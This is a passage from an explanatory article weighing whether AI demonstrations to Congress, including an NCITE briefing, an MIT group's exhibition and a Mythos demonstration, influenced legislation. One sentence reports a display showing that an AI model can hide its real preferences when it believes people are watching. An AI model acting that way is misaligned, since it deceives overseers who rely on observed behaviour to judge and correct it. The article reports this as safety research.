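The evidence therefore does not show that the briefing influenced legislation. It may have done so, since members seldom say which meeting persuaded them, and some may have supported a bill more readily after seeing the models answer. NCITE, which had good reason to publicize a result, wrote in April only that lawmakers were "grappling with how to regulate" such technology. The documented consequence is that the center received a second invitation, for the September exhibition.

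### Other demonstrations to Congress

Other groups had demonstrated alarming AI on Capitol Hill before NCITE did. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, hosted an exhibition for congressional staff with support from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* (2025) describes the two displays presented by MAIA, an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One used synthetic voices to make automated phone calls. The other presented evidence that an AI model can hide its real preferences when it believes people are watching.

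Alongside its displays, the MAIA team asked for hidden marks to make synthetic voices traceable and mandatory outside safety audits for the most advanced models. NCITE's published accounts of its April session contain no such requests, so the session's effect is harder to trace because there is no proposal to follow through Congress. The FRONTIER Act later included outside audits, but many organisations had asked for them, and MAIA does not credit the exhibition with changing any law or vote.

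The demonstration of Mythos in May is more likely to have had an immediate effect. CyberScoop reported that Ogles, the chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, was planning a hearing on the topic and that committee Democrats were requesting a classified briefing. The hearing took place within weeks. But Mythos had already been in the news for a month, and Ogles might have held the hearing even if he had not seen the demonstration.

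In July, members of the homeland security and China committees took part in a war game about China obtaining an AI model as capable as Mythos. In such an exercise, members have to decide how to respond to an attack, while a demonstration may show them only the threat. The committee called the war game bipartisan but reported no decisions from it.

None of these accounts offers evidence that a demonstration changed a vote, and recent votes could hardly have provided any. The House passed Pfluger's bill five months before the briefing, by a voice vote, which does not record individual positions. None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. A researcher could compare which AI bills attendees and non-attendees co-sponsored before and after April, but that would require an attendance list, which the committee has not published. The comparison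 would still be imperfect, because members who were already worried about AI were probably more likely to attend.
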